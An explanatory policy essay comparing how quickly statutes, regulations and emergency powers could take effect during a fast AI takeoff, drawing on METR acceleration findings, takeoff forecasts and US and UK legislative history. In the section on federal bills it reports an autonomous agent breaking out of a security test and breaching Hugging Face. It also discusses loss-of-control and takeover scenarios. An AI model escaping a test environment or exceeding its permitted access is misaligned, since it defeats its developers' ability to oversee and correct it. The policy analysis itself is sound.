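# How fast law can change in a fast AI takeoff: ordinary lawmaking and emergency powers compared

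## The time available and the dates that matter

A fast AI takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to about a year. A legislature usually needs months or years to pass a statute and bring it into force, while a president or minister can sign some kinds of order that take effect the same day. Whether a legal safeguard could arrive in time depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how long it takes to get from first warning to compliance. Forecasters disagree about how long a takeoff would last, but there is a fair amount of history on how long statutes and orders take.

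The *takeoff window* is the time lawmakers have to respond to a takeoff. It runs from the first credible sign of a takeoff to the point after which law can no longer affect it. The window may close without any dramatic event. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the "Point of No Return", when human decisions stop making a practical difference, from a visible takeover by AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects humans to lose control gradually, with no single moment at which anyone chooses it. An official who waits for a visible takeover will probably act too late.

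### How long a takeoff might last

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. People would have time to build new institutions during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. Many writers now also use "fast" for a takeoff of several months.

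The start and end points of a takeoff are also loosely defined. The classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, but Ajeya Cotra calls both terms slippery in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). Cotra proposes looking instead at effects in the physical world, measured by how many years of progress in batteries, materials or robotics, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year. These effects are easier to observe, but they may warn a regulator too late, because a takeoff inside a company's data centres could be over before batteries improve at all.

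Most recent estimates rest on one mechanism, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up the development of their successors. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the version that needs no new chips. That process starts when AI can run the whole development cycle, from research question to finished model, without people. A developer could then run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. This growing workforce would speed up progress, but good ideas get harder to find, which would slow it.

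Eth and Davidson's model depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if *r* is above one (about 70% as long at *r* = 2), and more time if *r* is below one. From past data on software progress and research staffing, they judged that *r* is probably above one, in which case the first fully automated systems could produce dramatically better ones "within months" on fixed hardware. They saw two main obstacles. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of model can take months. They thought workarounds plausible, since better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs. Still, the time needed for training makes a takeoff of days or weeks much less likely.

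The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff that runs through 2027, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

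Their forecasts have shifted considerably since. One milestone is the automated coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had shortened their timelines only slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, whether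 by law or otherwise.

### The present pace

A report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, changed their minds. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reading internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

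The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

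A doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labour, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.) Capability comes from training compute multiplied by better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If those two count about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and by perhaps ten times once the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. At Cotra's figure of ten times, a laboratory's researchers could do some 600 days of work at their old speed during a 60-day legal waiting period, though the models would advance by only about 120 days'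 worth at the old rate. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

METR's other measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with uncertainty about those times included and found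 that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, while a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure time horizons come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success, while most real jobs are messier. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do every 27-hour job.

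### The case for slower progress

Most of the doubters start from that messiness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those Google observed. Models' judgment also lags behind their coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

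A forecast can also go wrong at the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that METR's findings bear only on the automation of AI research. They give no reason to change course to anyone who already expected progress to stall after that for lack of data from other fields. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models a slower version of this step, in which AI's judgment about whether a measured gain has real value improves much more slowly than its skill at producing measurable gains. This change moves the arrival of expert-beating AI from June 2027 to February 2029, so the forecast depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

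Computing power may also become a limit. Tom Davidson, who helped to write the 2025 analysis, thinks the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back, but not the milder claim that it will do so later. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his views strongly towards an earlier date for full automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, which makes an explosion on fixed hardware less likely, though Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small.

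These arguments are better reasons to expect a slower takeoff than to expect none. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crisis comes late.

### Three windows

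It makes sense to test each legal instrument against three windows of two weeks, three months and one year, because no single length fits this evidence. The middle column below shows how far the time horizon would grow from 27 hours in each window if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Takeoff window | Time horizon at the end, on the present trend | Why consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 30 hours | Close to Bostrom's "fast"; also what remains of a longer takeoff if officials react late |
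| Three months | About 48 hours | The short end of Eth and Davidson's "within months" |
| One year | About 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks | The length of the *AI 2027* takeoff and of Cotra's extrapolation |

The one-year window has the most support. None of the forecasts above predicts a two-week takeoff, and on the present trend two weeks would bring growth of about 9%, far inside the measurement error. A two-week takeoff would have to break sharply with that trend, and the usual evaluations might miss it because, according to METR's page on time horizons, one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time.

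The two-week case matters mainly because officials can waste most of a longer takeoff. If they take ten weeks to accept that a three-month takeoff is happening, they have about three weeks left.

### Kinds of legal measure

A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, that normally takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. A *regulation* is a binding rule that a government agency makes under authority from a statute, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments.

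An *order* is a decision that one official can sign. The best-known American kind is the executive order, a president's instruction to the executive branch, which binds private companies only where a statute or the Constitution allows it. An emergency *directive* tells named bodies to take particular steps against an urgent threat, without prior comment. (In European Union law a "directive" is something else entirely, a legislative act that member states must turn into national law, often over about two years.)

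### Five dates in the life of a measure

News reports tend to give one date for a new law, generally the day somebody signed it. Five dates matter here:

1. **Recognition**: officials accept that an event calls for action.
2. **Decision**: the legislature, agency or official adopts the measure.
3. **Effective date**: the measure gains legal force.
4. **Compliance date**: those it covers must have done what it requires.
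5. **First enforcement**: an authority first uses the measure against someone who has not complied.

The *recognition lag*, between an event and the acceptance that it calls for action, is the easiest delay to overlook because no procedure sets its length. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of how long it can last. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, even though it is a specialist body and had access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted with some surprise that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Officials who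 depend on published findings would start later still, and would then have to decide whether they believed them.

A rule's compliance date may come after its effective date because companies may need time to install equipment, hire people or find out what the rule means. But a safeguard doesn't protect anyone until companies carry it out. Suppose the takeoff window is 90 days and the government orders AI companies to secure their models against theft. Officials recognise the danger on day 40 and sign the order on day 50. It takes effect at once but gives companies 30 days to do the work, so compliance is due on day 80. If officials had recognised the danger eleven days later, with everything else unchanged, the order would still have taken effect within the window, on day 61, but compliance would not have been due until day 91, after the window had closed.

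The first enforcement of a law often doesn't have to fall inside the window, because most large companies obey a clear legal duty before anyone takes them to court. But in a takeoff, a company that expects a decisive lead within weeks may care little about a fine that arrives next year. For the most resistant companies, the date that matters may therefore be the one on which an authority can stop them.

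### Why standing powers are faster

A *standing power* is authority that an existing statute gives an official to act without new legislation. US export controls are an example. Congress has already authorised the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of sensitive technology, so the department can impose a new restriction on advanced chips without a vote in Congress.

Creating a new power adds work between recognition and the effective date. Someone has to draft a bill and assemble a majority for it. If the statute leaves the details to an agency, as statutes on technical subjects often do, the agency then has to write regulations, which can take longer than passing the statute did. With a standing power, the legislature finished its part years ago. The later dates also tend to come sooner, because an office with trained staff already exists and the companies concerned know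 whom to contact.

Existing powers may fit a takeoff poorly because legislatures wrote most of them with other dangers in mind. An official who uses one has to stay within its subject and make any findings it requires. For instance, a power over exports does not obviously cover a training run that a domestic company conducts on its own computers. If the official interprets the power too broadly, a court may suspend the measure during the takeoff.

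A standing power also does not shorten the recognition lag, because someone still has to persuade the official who would sign. If a legislature acts before the takeoff begins, it can reduce that delay with a trigger clause, which brings a measure into effect when a stated condition occurs.

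## How long a new statute takes, in ordinary times and in a crisis

A legislature that wants to create a new standing power or a trigger clause must first pass a statute. Congress ordinarily takes between a couple of months and several years to pass one, and most bills never pass. In a crisis, a bill has become law less than three weeks after the first shock, and the UK Parliament has passed an act in a day. But a list of famous crisis statutes leaves out the emergency bills that never passed.

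### Where a bill loses time in Congress

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to one or more committees. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and a *markup*, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs have no deadline, and most bills never get past this stage.

In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor. They can move a bill very fast under a procedure called suspension of the rules, in which the House debates it for 40 minutes and passes it if two-thirds of those voting agree. They can also usually keep a bill they dislike off the floor. A majority of members can overrule them by signing a discharge petition, but only after the bill has spent 30 days in committee, counting just the days the House sits.

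The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects. If one does, the leaders may need *cloture*, a vote to end debate that takes 60 of the 100 senators. Under Senate rules, that vote comes two days after the request, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can insist on the whole procedure twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The two rounds take about a week even when the leaders have 60 votes.

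Both chambers must then pass the same text. One chamber can accept the other's version, the two can trade amendments, or they can appoint a joint committee to write a compromise. Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

In the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, members introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 became law. That is under 2%, although the figure slightly understates how many proposals were enacted, because leaders often fold small bills into large ones.

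Official records don't reliably show how long successful bills took. Every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends, so a proposal that needed five years may appear as a bill that passed in six months. Records can also overstate the time. The CARES Act, the main US economic relief law of the Covid-19 pandemic, is officially recorded as introduced in January 2019, about a year before the pandemic, because Senate leaders put its text into an old tax bill. An average across all laws includes both kinds of error, so it is safer to follow individual laws from their first version to the day their main duties began.

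| Law | Introduced | Signed | Main duties begin | Introduction to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok divestment law (US) | March 5, 2024 | April 24, 2024 | January 19, 2025 | 320 days |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | January 16, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | May 19, 2026 | 488 days |
| SB 53 (California) | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 359 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | About 22 months |

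The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them. Hardly anyone in Congress opposed it, but 23 months passed between the introduction of the first version and the date platforms had to comply. Its sponsors introduced that version in June 2024 and the Senate passed it in December, but the Congress ended before the House voted, so they had to start again. The House passed the new version by 409 votes to 2, and once it became law, platforms had a year to set up their removal systems.

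Congress passed the TikTok law, which required the app's Chinese owner to sell its US business or face a ban, about as fast as it passes any law without an acute emergency. A House committee approved the bill unanimously two days after its introduction, and the House passed it six days later. The bill then stalled in the Senate, and House leaders got it through by attaching a revised version to a foreign aid package that the Senate badly wanted. The law still gave the owner 270 days to comply, and when the deadline came, the incoming president, Donald Trump, put off enforcement for about a year.

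### California and New York

The first American statutes aimed specifically at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, were two state laws. Both impose governance, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added its main transparency duties in July, soon after the experts had reported. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. The core of the text was signed less than three months after it was published, but only because the state had already spent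 more than a year debating the issue.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It gives no official the power to halt a training run. California's ordinary statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year. The legislature can make a statute take effect immediately by declaring it urgent, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

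New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. As of December 5, 2026, a year and a half after the legislature passed it, its duties have not begun. The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law have had similar long delays.

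### Federal bills in December 2026

The House and Senate had dozens of AI bills before them by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The AI Kill Switch Act is the closest thing so far to an attempt at emergency legislation on AI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken out of a security test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the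 Director of National Intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the power would cover a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend.

Drafting took two days at most after the disclosure, but four months later the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes several features that would limit its use in a takeoff:

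- The department's rules would be due 90 days after enactment, which is about the whole of a three-month window.
- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so a company could lawfully stay silent for all of a two-week window.
- The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

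A takeoff would probably begin with unreleased models too, because a developer would use them for its own research before releasing them. The penalties are more serious, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The broader bills have run into a dispute over *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework for AI in exchange for preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). One safety group objected that the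 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. A week later, Broadband Breakfast found no matching bill text. Anyone relying on a federal bill that preempts state law would need to know whether preemption would begin before the federal duties do, because existing state safeguards would then end before the federal ones applied.

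Senators have had similar trouble. Their negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and preempt state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the Senate talks the most likely route to a law in 2026 but still expected a difficult path. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks including loss of control. In mid-September, the second-ranking Senate Republican, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to getting a vote, and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*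 (2026).

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before that date. In January he takes the fourth-ranking post in a House that his party will control, which should make a hearing and a floor vote much easier to get. Passing the bill in the Senate will be harder. In a letter of November 19, Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) said Democrats could hold up to 56 seats, which would leave them four votes short of cloture and eleven short of overriding a veto. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

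Hickenlooper thinks the Senate is moving too slowly and wants its next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation ready on the first day, possibly including a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems autonomously improving themselves). He also suggests a select committee on AI, and the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one shared by both chambers. A dedicated committee could get agreement on a text before a crisis and would spare the leaders some fights over which existing committee has jurisdiction, but it would not change the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

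The AI measures nearest to passing are about chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. One of the three would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill, as Congress also did with the TikTok law, is a good way around a crowded calendar. But the defence bill usually passes in December, so lawmakers responding to a takeoff that began in February would have to find another bill.

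### Five statutes passed in a crisis

The next table gives two durations for each of five emergency laws. The longer one runs from an early public sign of the crisis to signature, and the shorter one from the first public text to signature. (In the UK the equivalent of signature is royal assent, the monarch's formal approval.)

| Statute | Early public sign | Signed | From that sign | From first public text |
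|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | September 11, 2001: terrorist attacks | October 26, 2001 | 45 days | 37 days |
| US bank rescue | September 15, 2008: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | October 3, 2008 | 18 days | 13 days |
| CARES Act | January 21, 2020: first confirmed US Covid-19 case | March 27, 2020 | 66 days | 8 days |
| UK Coronavirus Act | January 31, 2020: first confirmed UK cases | March 25, 2020 | 54 days | 6 days |
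| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | March 27, 2025: owner announces plans to close the Scunthorpe furnaces | April 12, 2025 | 16 days | Same day |

**The USA PATRIOT Act** expanded the government's powers to conduct surveillance and fight money laundering. The Justice Department circulated a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks, partly by reviving requests for powers that it had failed to get in earlier years. Members of both parties wanted to act, but they spent five weeks arguing over the text. The House Judiciary Committee approved a more cautious version 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it with something closer to the Senate's bill just before the floor vote. The final Senate vote was 98 to 1. Congress set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which made it easier for doubters to vote yes.

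**The 2008 bank rescue**, formally the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. Treasury staff had written a contingency memo for a rescue in April, five months before Lehman failed. Their first proposal to Congress, on September 20, was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury Secretary's decisions. Congress added oversight and limits on executives' pay. On September 29 the House rejected the revised bill by 228 votes to 205, although the president and the leaders of both parties supported it. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 7% that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, put the package into an old House bill and passed it on October 1. The House passed it on October 3.

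The defeat delayed the bill by only four days. That was partly luck, because stocks fell within hours and members could see the harm of voting no. A failed vote on AI would probably produce no such signal, and stock prices might even rise.

**The CARES Act** provided about $2 trillion in relief. Senate Republicans published their first version on March 19, 2020, Democrats blocked it in procedural votes on March 22 and 23, and the Senate unanimously passed a renegotiated version on March 25. House leaders hoped to approve it without a recorded vote to spare members the trip. Representative Thomas Massie threatened to demand one, so enough members had to return to Washington to make a quorum.

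Most of the 66 days passed before anyone wrote the bill. The president declared a national emergency on March 13, 52 days after the first confirmed case, and signed the act two weeks later. Congress had passed smaller measures before the act, so it had recognized part of the problem sooner, but recognizing the scale of the emergency still took far longer than legislative procedure did.

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 was more than 300 pages long and went through Parliament in six days. This was possible because officials had begun the drafting years earlier. After Exercise Cygnus, a government simulation of a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016, they prepared a draft pandemic influenza bill with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In early 2020 they adapted it to the new disease. The act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly, simplified the registration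 of deaths and gave officials powers over potentially infectious people.

The drafters had prepared for an influenza pandemic that would overwhelm services, and had not planned on closing most of the economy to stop the disease. Ministers imposed the national lockdown in England under a standing power in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The regulations took effect on March 26, the day ministers made them, and Parliament approved them later.

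**The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025** has the most in common with an order to an AI company. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close Britain's last two blast furnaces and had stopped buying enough raw materials to keep them running. A blast furnace that goes cold is extremely difficult to restart, so the government had to act before the materials ran out. It recalled Parliament from its Easter break to sit on a Saturday, and the bill passed both Houses, received royal assent and took effect that day. The act lets ministers direct a steel company in England to keep its plant running, and lets officials enter the site and take over if the company refuses. Disobeying a direction can mean up to two years in prison.

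### What the fast statutes had in common

All five followed an emergency that ordinary people could see or that had an obvious deadline. An AI takeoff might be neither visible to them nor tied to a deadline. A member of Congress cannot use METR's redacted report on Anthropic to show people an emergency as clearly as a burning building would.

Text drafted in advance helped in three of the cases but was not essential. Senate staff assembled most of the CARES Act in days, and the steel act was short enough to write almost from scratch. Officials can write a bill quickly if they are willing to give a minister broad power and leave the details for later. The 2008 proposal was the extreme example, and members distrusted it largely because it was so broad. A prepared text probably saves more time in persuading people than in drafting, because they have already argued about its riskiest clauses.

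Control of the calendar is easier to show. In every case, the people who decide what comes to a vote wanted a vote. This partly explains Britain's speed, because the government there normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so it can put all the stages of a bill into one sitting. American leaders can clear the House floor but still need unanimous consent or 60 votes in the Senate. They can also lose a vote they have scheduled, as the 2008 defeat shows.

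The executive also supported all five laws and had proposed most of them. Comparable American cases in which Congress forced emergency powers on an unwilling president are hard to find. This is currently a serious problem for federal AI legislation. The Kill Switch Act followed a public incident and had a text within two days, but neither House leaders nor the president supported it.

The fast laws mostly authorized spending or gave the government powers. Lasting rules for an industry took much longer to agree, even after the same shock. The bank rescue became law 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, but the Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote the rules of banking, became law 674 days after it. Many of those rules then had to wait for regulations. A power to pause one company's training run is therefore a more realistic aim for emergency legislation than a licensing system for AI developers.

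### How far survivorship bias flatters the list

People remember these laws because they passed. A fair test would begin with a list of shocks and count how many produced a statute within, say, three months. Several recent American shocks would count against Congress:

- **The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010.** Eleven workers died and oil flowed for almost three months. The House passed a drilling safety bill in July, but the Senate never did.
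- **The Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012.** Four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six too few.
- **The Zika epidemic, 2016.** President Obama asked for emergency money in February and signed a smaller sum into law at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season.
- **The East Palestine train derailment, February 2023.** Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill within a month. It cleared committee in May and never came to a vote in the full Senate.

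These cases were also hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do show that Congress can fail to pass a bill even when there has been a visible disaster and the text is ready. Three of the four bills would have put new restrictions on an industry or its customers, and organised opponents had time to rally as public attention faded. A bill restricting AI companies looks more like those three than like the CARES Act, which offered something to nearly everyone. The 18 days of 2008 are best read as roughly how fast Congress can act when almost everything goes right, and planners should give substantial weight to the possibility that it passes nothing.

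A severe enough AI incident could change the politics very quickly. In September 2026, after stark warnings from the AI industry, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described an unusual convergence between the parties. This convergence led to no vote before the midterm elections, but nobody had died. In August 2001, Congress had shown little interest in the powers it granted that October, after the September 11 attacks.

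### Emergency regulations in the United Kingdom

British ministers can also make law without passing a new statute. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government issue emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including seizing property, banning specified activities and suspending other laws. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can take effect within hours.

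The act sets strict conditions. An emergency must be happening, have happened or be about to happen. The act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food or energy. The new provisions must be urgently necessary and proportionate to the threat, and existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak to deal with it.

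Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or create an offence with a prison term of more than three months. Courts can strike them down, unlike an act of Parliament.

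An AI-driven cyberattack on the power grid would easily meet the definition. A sudden rise in capability inside a laboratory would be much harder to fit, because ministers would have to argue that serious damage was about to occur while everything outside the laboratory still looked normal. The short maximum prison sentence might not deter a company that expected a decisive lead. The regulations could also do little about a training run in another country, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

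No government used these powers in the act's first twenty years, even during the pandemic. Ministers could use the 1984 public health act for the lockdown, which made it harder to claim that existing law was inadequate. A government that can pass a statute in a day also gains little from regulations that expire in a month. The powers would be most useful if Parliament could not meet, or if even one day was too long to wait.

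A more specific power may apply to AI through its infrastructure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give directions to regulated organisations when a threat to their computer systems endangers national security. The government wrote this power mainly with hackers in mind. To use it to stop a developer's own training run, a minister would have to show that the run itself was such a threat.

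## How long an ordinary regulation takes

A US agency that follows the ordinary procedure needs about 90 days to bring a major rule into force, even if it spends no time on drafting, review or reading comments. In practice, most major rules take more than a year. These delays also hold up any new statute that leaves its details to an agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules, but the department has spent more than four years on a rule about reporting cyberattacks.

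The ordinary sequence of proposal, public comments and final rule is called *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets its basic requirements. Federal agencies publish an average of more than 2,000 final rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. Only about 4% of the final rules they published between January 2013 and January 2025 were *major* rules, the ones with the largest economic effects.

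### From first draft to legal force

The agency's staff draft the rule and a *preamble* that explains the reasons for it. For the most expensive rules, they must also estimate costs and benefits and compare alternatives. Some agencies start by asking the public for information through an *advance notice of proposed rulemaking*. No general law limits how long this work can take, though the statute behind a particular rule may set a deadline.

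The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks significant rules against the law and the president's priorities. A 1993 executive order by President Clinton requires this review and normally gives OIRA up to 90 days, with possible extensions. The order sets no minimum, so OIRA could clear a draft in a day if the president wanted it to.

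An agency can also withdraw a rule at this stage. On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent OIRA a final rule meant to replace parts of the Biden administration's framework for AI exports. The bureau withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Once OIRA clears a proposal, the agency publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. The APA requires an opportunity to comment but doesn't say how long it must last. Layne (2025) explains in *How Long Is Long Enough?* that the Supreme Court has recognised 30 days as a baseline, while the 60 days that many agencies allow comes from executive orders and is not a legal requirement. Courts ask whether the public had a meaningful chance to comment, but they disagree about how to test that.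 Complex rules generally need longer periods, so a 30-day period for a highly technical AI rule would carry some legal risk, although real urgency would help the agency defend it.

The agency then has to respond to the public comments. It can group similar ones, but courts expect a response to every material point and may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

An agency must also publish a new proposal and take comments again if the final rule differs so much from the original proposal that the public could not have seen the change coming. On the present trend, METR's time horizon would more than double during a five-month rulemaking. A capability threshold that looked sensible in the proposal might be out of date by the time the rule is final, and the agency could not freely rewrite it.

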